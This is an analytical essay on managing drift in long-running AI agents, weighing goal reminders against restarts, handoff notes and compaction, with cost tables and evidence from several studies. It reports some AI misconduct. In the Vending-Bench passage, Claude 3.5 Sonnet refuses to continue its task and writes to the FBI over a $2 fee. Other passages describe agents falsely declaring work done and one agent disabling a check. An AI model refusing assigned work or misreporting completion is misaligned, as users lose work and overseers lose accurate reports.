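With caching, a reminder's position affects cost more than its length does. The stored computation for each token depends on the tokens before it, so if a word changes at the start of the context, everything after it is charged at full price again. Adding a sentence at the end leaves the cache intact.

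The table prices reused text at a tenth of the normal rate, as in Ji's example, and excludes any extra charge for storing text in the cache. The right-hand column converts the cost into tokens at full price. With caching and no reminders, the run costs the equivalent of 2.19 million full-price tokens.

| Reminder of 50 tokens | Extra tokens read | Extra cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, every step, all copies stay | 1,005,000 | 109,500 |
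| At the end, every step, only the latest stays | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At the end, every ten steps, all copies stay | 96,000 | 10,500 |
| At the end, every ten steps, each replaces the last | 9,550 | About 156,000 |
| At the start, rewritten every ten steps | 10,000 | About 1.87 million |
| At the start, rewritten every step | 10,000 | About 17.9 million |

Deleting old reminders can cost more than keeping them. If the harness waits until step 20 to remove the reminder from step 10, the 9,000 cached tokens after it lose their discount. That costs the equivalent of 8,100 tokens, whereas leaving the reminder there for the rest of the run would cost about 900. Removing a reminder after one step avoids this problem, because the only text after it is new anyway.

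The last two rows apply only if the text changes, for example because it includes the agent's progress. An unchanging goal at the start stays in the cache. OPENDEV therefore separates the stable part of its system prompt from the part that varies, and Bui reports that caching cuts the input cost of the stable part by about 88%.

Model providers have also made it easier to add instructions later. Willison notes that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts system messages mid-conversation, so a developer can update the instructions without resending the whole system prompt and losing the cache. Anthropic is testing system messages that stay in the model's context only for the current turn. These messages don't accumulate, and the cache stays intact when they expire. But a turn can contain many steps, so the agent may still read such a message many times.

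A reminder is cheap if the harness adds it to the end of the context instead of rewriting the start. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. With the same tenfold discount, input for the whole run would cost about $17.50, and adding a reminder at every step and keeping all the copies would add about 88 cents. Rewriting the start of the context at every step would bring the total to about $161. Recitation costs somewhat more than a harness's reminder because the model has to write the text, and output costs $40 per million tokens. Writing 50 tokens at every step would add 40 cents, not counting the cost of rereading them.

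Goal checks by a second model can use far more tokens. If the second model rereads the entire run at every step, it reads another 20.1 million tokens. If it reads only the 50-token goal and the latest 1,000 tokens at each step, it reads 210,000 in total, but it might miss that the parser agent has been repairing the same test runner for 27 steps.

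## Ending the session early instead

Premise 4 is that the benefits of restating the goal outweigh its drawbacks and exceed the benefits of a shorter session. A session bound is a limit on turns, tokens or time, after which the agent stops or continues with a fresh context. This removes the long history to which a reminder would add the goal.

### Stopping, restarting and delegating

The simplest way to limit a session is to stop it after a fixed number of steps. When the parser agent reaches step 25, for example, the harness ends the run and gives the user whatever the agent has produced. The user then decides whether to start again and with what instructions.

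In a restart, the harness opens a new session itself. The new context holds the system prompt, the user's request and a handoff note, a short text about the work so far. The files still contain the first agent's changes, but the new agent learns about them only from the note or by reading the files.

The harness can also let the agent give parts of the job to subagents, each of which starts with a fresh context and returns only a result. At step 18, the parser agent could ask a subagent to make the tests run faster. The subagent might still spend 27 steps on the test runner, but those steps would stay in its own context. The main agent would get back a line or two, and its history would still be mostly work on the date bug.

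### Microsoft's limit on Bing Chat

In early 2023, Microsoft capped sessions with its new Bing chatbot at five turns, each made up of a user's question and Bing's reply, and daily use at 50 turns. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that Bing had sometimes gone off topic or given rude answers, and that there was a backlash against the cap.

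Microsoft expected the cap to affect few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limit to six turns, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that it had reached 20 per session by 25 March. Microsoft's post explains why the company chose short sessions, but it doesn't compare capped and uncapped chats, so it doesn't show how well short sessions worked.

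A hard stop suits search because the next question often doesn't depend on the previous one. Stopping the parser agent at step 25, however, would leave the test runner half-repaired and the date bug unfixed.

### What a restart removes

A restart removes the 27 steps of test-runner work from the agent's context, where a reminder would leave them for the agent to imitate. Menon and colleagues didn't try restarts in their goal-reversal test, but a restart would have given the models the new goal without the contrary example in their history.

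A restart doesn't undo anything the agent has done. If the parser agent edited `reports` at step 38, the edit is still there in any new session, but the record explaining it is gone. The harness should therefore list the agent's changes before it clears the context, as in the recovery procedure by El Hamraoui and colleagues. For code, version control can supply the list.

### What a restart loses

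Some of the lost knowledge is easy to recover. By step 25, the parser agent may have learned that the folder contains two date functions and that the program uses only one. If the handoff note omits this, the new agent can relearn it by reading the same files. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* lists duplicated work among the problems Anthropic had with agents that forgot earlier sessions.

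The reasons for earlier decisions are harder to recover. Suppose the agent considered an obvious fix at step 20 and rejected it because it would break dates before 1970. The code doesn't record that decision, so the new agent may well make the fix. Temporary changes cause a similar problem. The parser agent switched off the strict date check at step 12, and a new agent that finds it off has no particular reason to think it should be on.

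The folder limit can disappear as well, since a handoff note is a summary and summaries often lose limits.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is hard to know which parts of a context later steps will need, and that discarding the wrong ones can cause failures. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the context and lets the agent read selected parts. With such a log, the new parser agent could look up why its predecessor had touched the date check. But, like Saha's coding agent with its saved notes, it might never look. The log is therefore a useful backup for the handoff note but a poor replacement.

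### A restart also restates the goal

A new session has to begin with a statement of the job, so every restart restates the goal. Restarting raises the same questions as reminders, including whose words the harness uses and whether they cover what the user added at step 30.

Suppose the harness restarts the parser agent at step 35 and lets it write the whole handoff: "The test runner is nearly fixed. Finish it, then run all the tests." The new agent would start with the detour as its goal. The same note would do less harm in a to-do file during a long session, because the context would still contain the user's request.

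A safer handoff keeps the harness's records separate from the agent's own account. The harness copies the original request and the message from step 30 word for word, then lists the changed files and failing tests. The agent adds its findings, its reasons and any temporary changes it made. The new agent can then treat "the runner is nearly fixed" as the previous agent's opinion and not as an instruction from the user.

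Models have become better at writing notes for later use. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models that played Pokémon and saved notes to files. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the game's second town, and two of its 31 files contained almost the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Opus is also the better player, so the badges don't measure the value of the notes. But a harness that used Sonnet's files to hand work to a new session would have passed on mostly trivia.

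### Anthropic's agents in shifts

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared long agent projects to software projects staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Agents given only a broad request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website, failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left a half-finished feature for the agent in the next session to figure out. In later sessions, some saw that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

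Anthropic's solution starts with an initializer agent, which runs once. It expands the user's request into a list of features (over 200 for the website), marks each one as failing, and sets up a progress file and version control. Every later session works on the list a little at a time and has to leave the code in a state that another developer could build on without cleaning it up first.

The list makes the goal harder to lose, because a later agent can't mistake a half-built website for a finished one if 120 entries are still marked as failing. But this depends on the initializer having understood the request and on later agents not changing the entries. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk about the method, reports that the team stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown. A harness could go further by making the descriptions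 read-only, so that agents can change only the pass marks.

A March 2026 post by Anthropic compares restarts, which it calls context resets, with compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety": it began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Resets stopped this behavior but compaction didn't, so Anthropic considered resets essential for that model, despite the extra complexity, tokens and delay.

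With Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had largely disappeared, and the engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Opus 4.5 still needed the work divided into single features, but Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for over two hours without that division. Anthropic has since described the resets as "dead weight" in two other posts.

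These reports come from one company writing about its own products, and they don't compare success rates with and without resets. They are also mainly about agents that stop too early, which is a different problem from an agent that keeps fiddling with a test runner. For the Opus 4.5 agents, Anthropic dropped resets and used compaction, but it kept written goals and goal checks. A planner first wrote a full specification. Before each stretch of work, the builder and a separate evaluator agreed in a file on what would count as done, and the evaluator then tested the result.

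Compaction also works better with newer models. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of the amount of compaction allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Letting Opus 4.6 start subagents added 2.8% to the best single-agent result. A developer who adopted restarts for an older model should therefore test whether they are still necessary with a newer one.

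### Failures and full memory in Vending-Bench

If agents failed because their context was full, a developer could end each session before it filled. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Each of the nine models had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

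On average, every model eventually stopped making sales, but the day it stopped was only weakly related to the day its memory filled up. The correlation between the two was 0.167 across the nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

The correlation is weak evidence because its value depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to 0.81. A high correlation wouldn't prove much either, since a model that sends many messages per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit in fewer days. The individual gaps are more convincing. A restart just before the memory filled would have interrupted Sonnet while it was doing well and come too late for Haiku.

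The runs usually went wrong after a small misunderstanding. The agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning of the delivery date, failed to stock the machine and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet refused at message 391 and did not resume work before the run ended at message 1,076.

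This result is discouraging for late reminders, although the message never states the mission. Such a run can also recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working on the task at message 245 and started selling again more than 800 messages later, after it noticed the date on an email.

Sonnet's run also shows a weakness of trimming. The harness kept dropping the oldest text, but refusals took up more and more of the newest 30,000 tokens. A restart would have removed all the refusals. But if Sonnet had written the handoff note, it would probably have told its successor that the business was dead. A note from the harness listing the cash balance and the stock in storage would have been much more useful.

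Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. This result favours shorter histories, but it comes from one small model, with five runs per setting and large differences between runs. All nine models tested are also well out of date.

### Reminders and shorter histories on the same tasks

No published experiment appears to compare reminders with session bounds for agents that have drifted. A few studies make related comparisons.

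The closest one with agents comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*. Their agent writes a subgoal, acts until it judges the subgoal complete, and then replaces the detailed record of those steps with a summary. During subgoal $n$, its working memory is

$$m = (g_0, s_0,\ \ldots,\ g_{n-1}, s_{n-1},\ g_n,\ \text{steps taken towards } g_n)$$

where $g_i$ is a subgoal and $s_i$ the summary of what happened while the agent pursued it. The agent can also retrieve the full record of an earlier subgoal. This is a small restart after each subgoal, within one session.

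With GPT-4 Turbo and a limit of 30 steps, the method raised the average success rate across five kinds of task from 21% to 42%, but it brought no improvement in Gripper, where the agent moves objects between rooms. In Tyreworld, where the agent changes a car tyre, the researchers also tested subgoals without deletion.

| What the agent had in Tyreworld | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
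| All past steps, no subgoals | 10% | 28.4 |
| Subgoals and all past steps | 40% | 22.8 |
| Subgoals, with summaries of finished ones and retrieval | 60% | 19.0 |
| The same without retrieval | 50% | 21.2 |
| Subgoals, with only the last observation from finished ones | 30% | 26.2 |

Writing down the current subgoal accounts for 30 points of the improvement, and clearing away finished steps for another 20. The last row is a warning about handoff notes. When the agent lost the details and got no proper summary, it did no better than with the full history. (The paper's text implies 40% for this row, but its table gives 30%.)

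All these success rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that there were only ten tasks, so the difference between 40% and 60% would be two tasks. The subgoals are the agent's own next steps, not the user's original request, and the researchers measured success rather than drift. So the experiment suggests that stating a goal and shortening the history can each help, and that they work well together, but it can't show which reduces drift more.

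Chat experiments favour the fresh start more clearly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, GPT-4o did much better when a new conversation began with all the user's messages than when the old conversation ended with a recap of them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with changing requirements. In both cases, the new conversation contained only the right goal. But the old conversations contained little that the model needed, so these tests don't measure the harm of losing useful information. An agent that has spent 30 steps learning how a program works would lose more of it by starting over.

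The wording of a restatement may explain part of the gap in some systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studies chatbots that search documents before they answer. It reports that BM25, a keyword search method, found less supporting evidence with a recap than with the same pieces in a single message, although the recap added only a framing sentence. HippoRAG, another search method, found at least as much evidence with a recap as with the complete original question.

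Some evidence also supports staying in the old session. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied persona drift, a change in how a model presents itself. For example, a model that normally claims to have no preferences may name Python as its favourite language after a long coding session. The study copied real sessions at various points and asked each copy unrelated questions, so the questions couldn't affect the original session. As a control, it asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

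In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared by the first measurement, and compaction didn't reliably reverse it. Inserting a short exchange with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the intended style restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested, without a restart. When agents continued the same task, the old history made their tool calls more accurate. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the task information in that history.

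This may not carry over to goals, because a model's tone is probably easier to reset than a plan it has followed for 27 steps. Placebo exchanges also suggested that the effect was a general reset of style, so the content of the reminder may have mattered little. The result on tool calls is more relevant to the parser agent, because it shows that a restart can lose something useful even when the agent's behaviour has changed.

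On this evidence, premise 4 is unproven. A fair test would continue the parser agent's run from step 45 three times, once with a reminder, once with a restart and a note from the harness, and once with neither. It would need to measure how many steps each agent spent relearning the code and whether it returned to the date bug.

### What splitting a run saves

The cost of the two methods is easier to compare. In the earlier example, a run of 200 steps with 1,000 new tokens per step reads 20.1 million tokens. If the harness divides it into four sessions of 50 steps, the total is

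$$4 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 5.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

A handoff note of 2,000 tokens adds 0.3 million tokens of reading, because the agent rereads it at each of the 150 steps in the last three sessions. This brings the split run's total to 5.4 million tokens, 73% less than the unsplit run.

Caching reduces the money saved, because most of the text in a long session is discounted. The table uses the same prices as before and leaves out output costs and the extra charge for writing to the cache.

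| Run of 200 steps | Tokens read | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 20.1 million | $17.52 |
| One session, 50-token reminder at every step | 21.1 million | $18.40 |
| Four sessions with handoff notes | 5.4 million | $5.80 |

The split run saves about $11.70, while the reminders cost 88 cents. The calculation optimistically assumes that the new agents repeat no work. But with caching, each of the last three sessions could take 54 extra steps before input for the split run cost as much as input for the single session. The user would still have to wait for those steps and pay for their output.

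Restarting saves tokens only because it shortens the context. A harness that compacted the history to a 2,000-token summary every 50 steps would also read 5.4 million tokens. Compared with that, a restart saves nothing, and it uses more tokens if the agent has to repeat any work. Anthropic can therefore reasonably count extra token use as a drawback of resets.

### Matching the method to the task

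How much a restart loses depends mainly on whether the job divides into parts. The risk of restarting depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions and whether there is a test for when the job is done.

| Task | Separable | Reversible | Test for completion | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 40 data files to a new format | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each file | A fresh session for each file, with the same request |
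| Fix the date bug in `parser` | Only partly | Yes, with version control | Yes | One session with event-based reminders, and a restart if progress stops |
| Clear out an old inbox | Yes | Not once emails are gone for good | No | Short sessions, the user's exact instruction in each, and a delete tool that needs approval |
| Write a report that weighs many sources | Hardly | Yes | No | One session with the request pinned, and a person who reads drafts |

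An agent converting data files needs nothing from file 12 when it converts file 13. A reminder would work, but a fresh session is cheaper and keeps the agent from copying a mistake from one file into the next. Fresh sessions would probably also suit Ji's agent, which settled into a repetitive pattern while reviewing résumés, if the harness gave every session the same criteria.

Ending the session early suits the report less well, because the agent's judgement about one source depends on what it has read in the others, and a short note can't hold all of that. With no test to run, a new agent would also have to rely on the previous agent's account of how much was finished. Restating the request is the lower-risk choice, at least while the draft is still about the right subject.

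Neither method is enough to protect the inbox. Restarting after the first wrong deletion would stop the agent from copying that mistake, but the email would still be gone. Short sessions could add risk if a handoff left out the instruction to wait for approval.

The date bug falls in between, because the agent has to understand the code but can record most of what matters in a page. Its tests are also a better signal for when to restart than a fixed number of steps. The harness could remind the agent of the full request after ten steps without a new result on the bug. In the run with the slow tests, that would be around step 28. If another ten steps brought no new result, the harness would save the list of changed files, ask the agent for the reason behind each change, and start a new session with the user's own words at the top.
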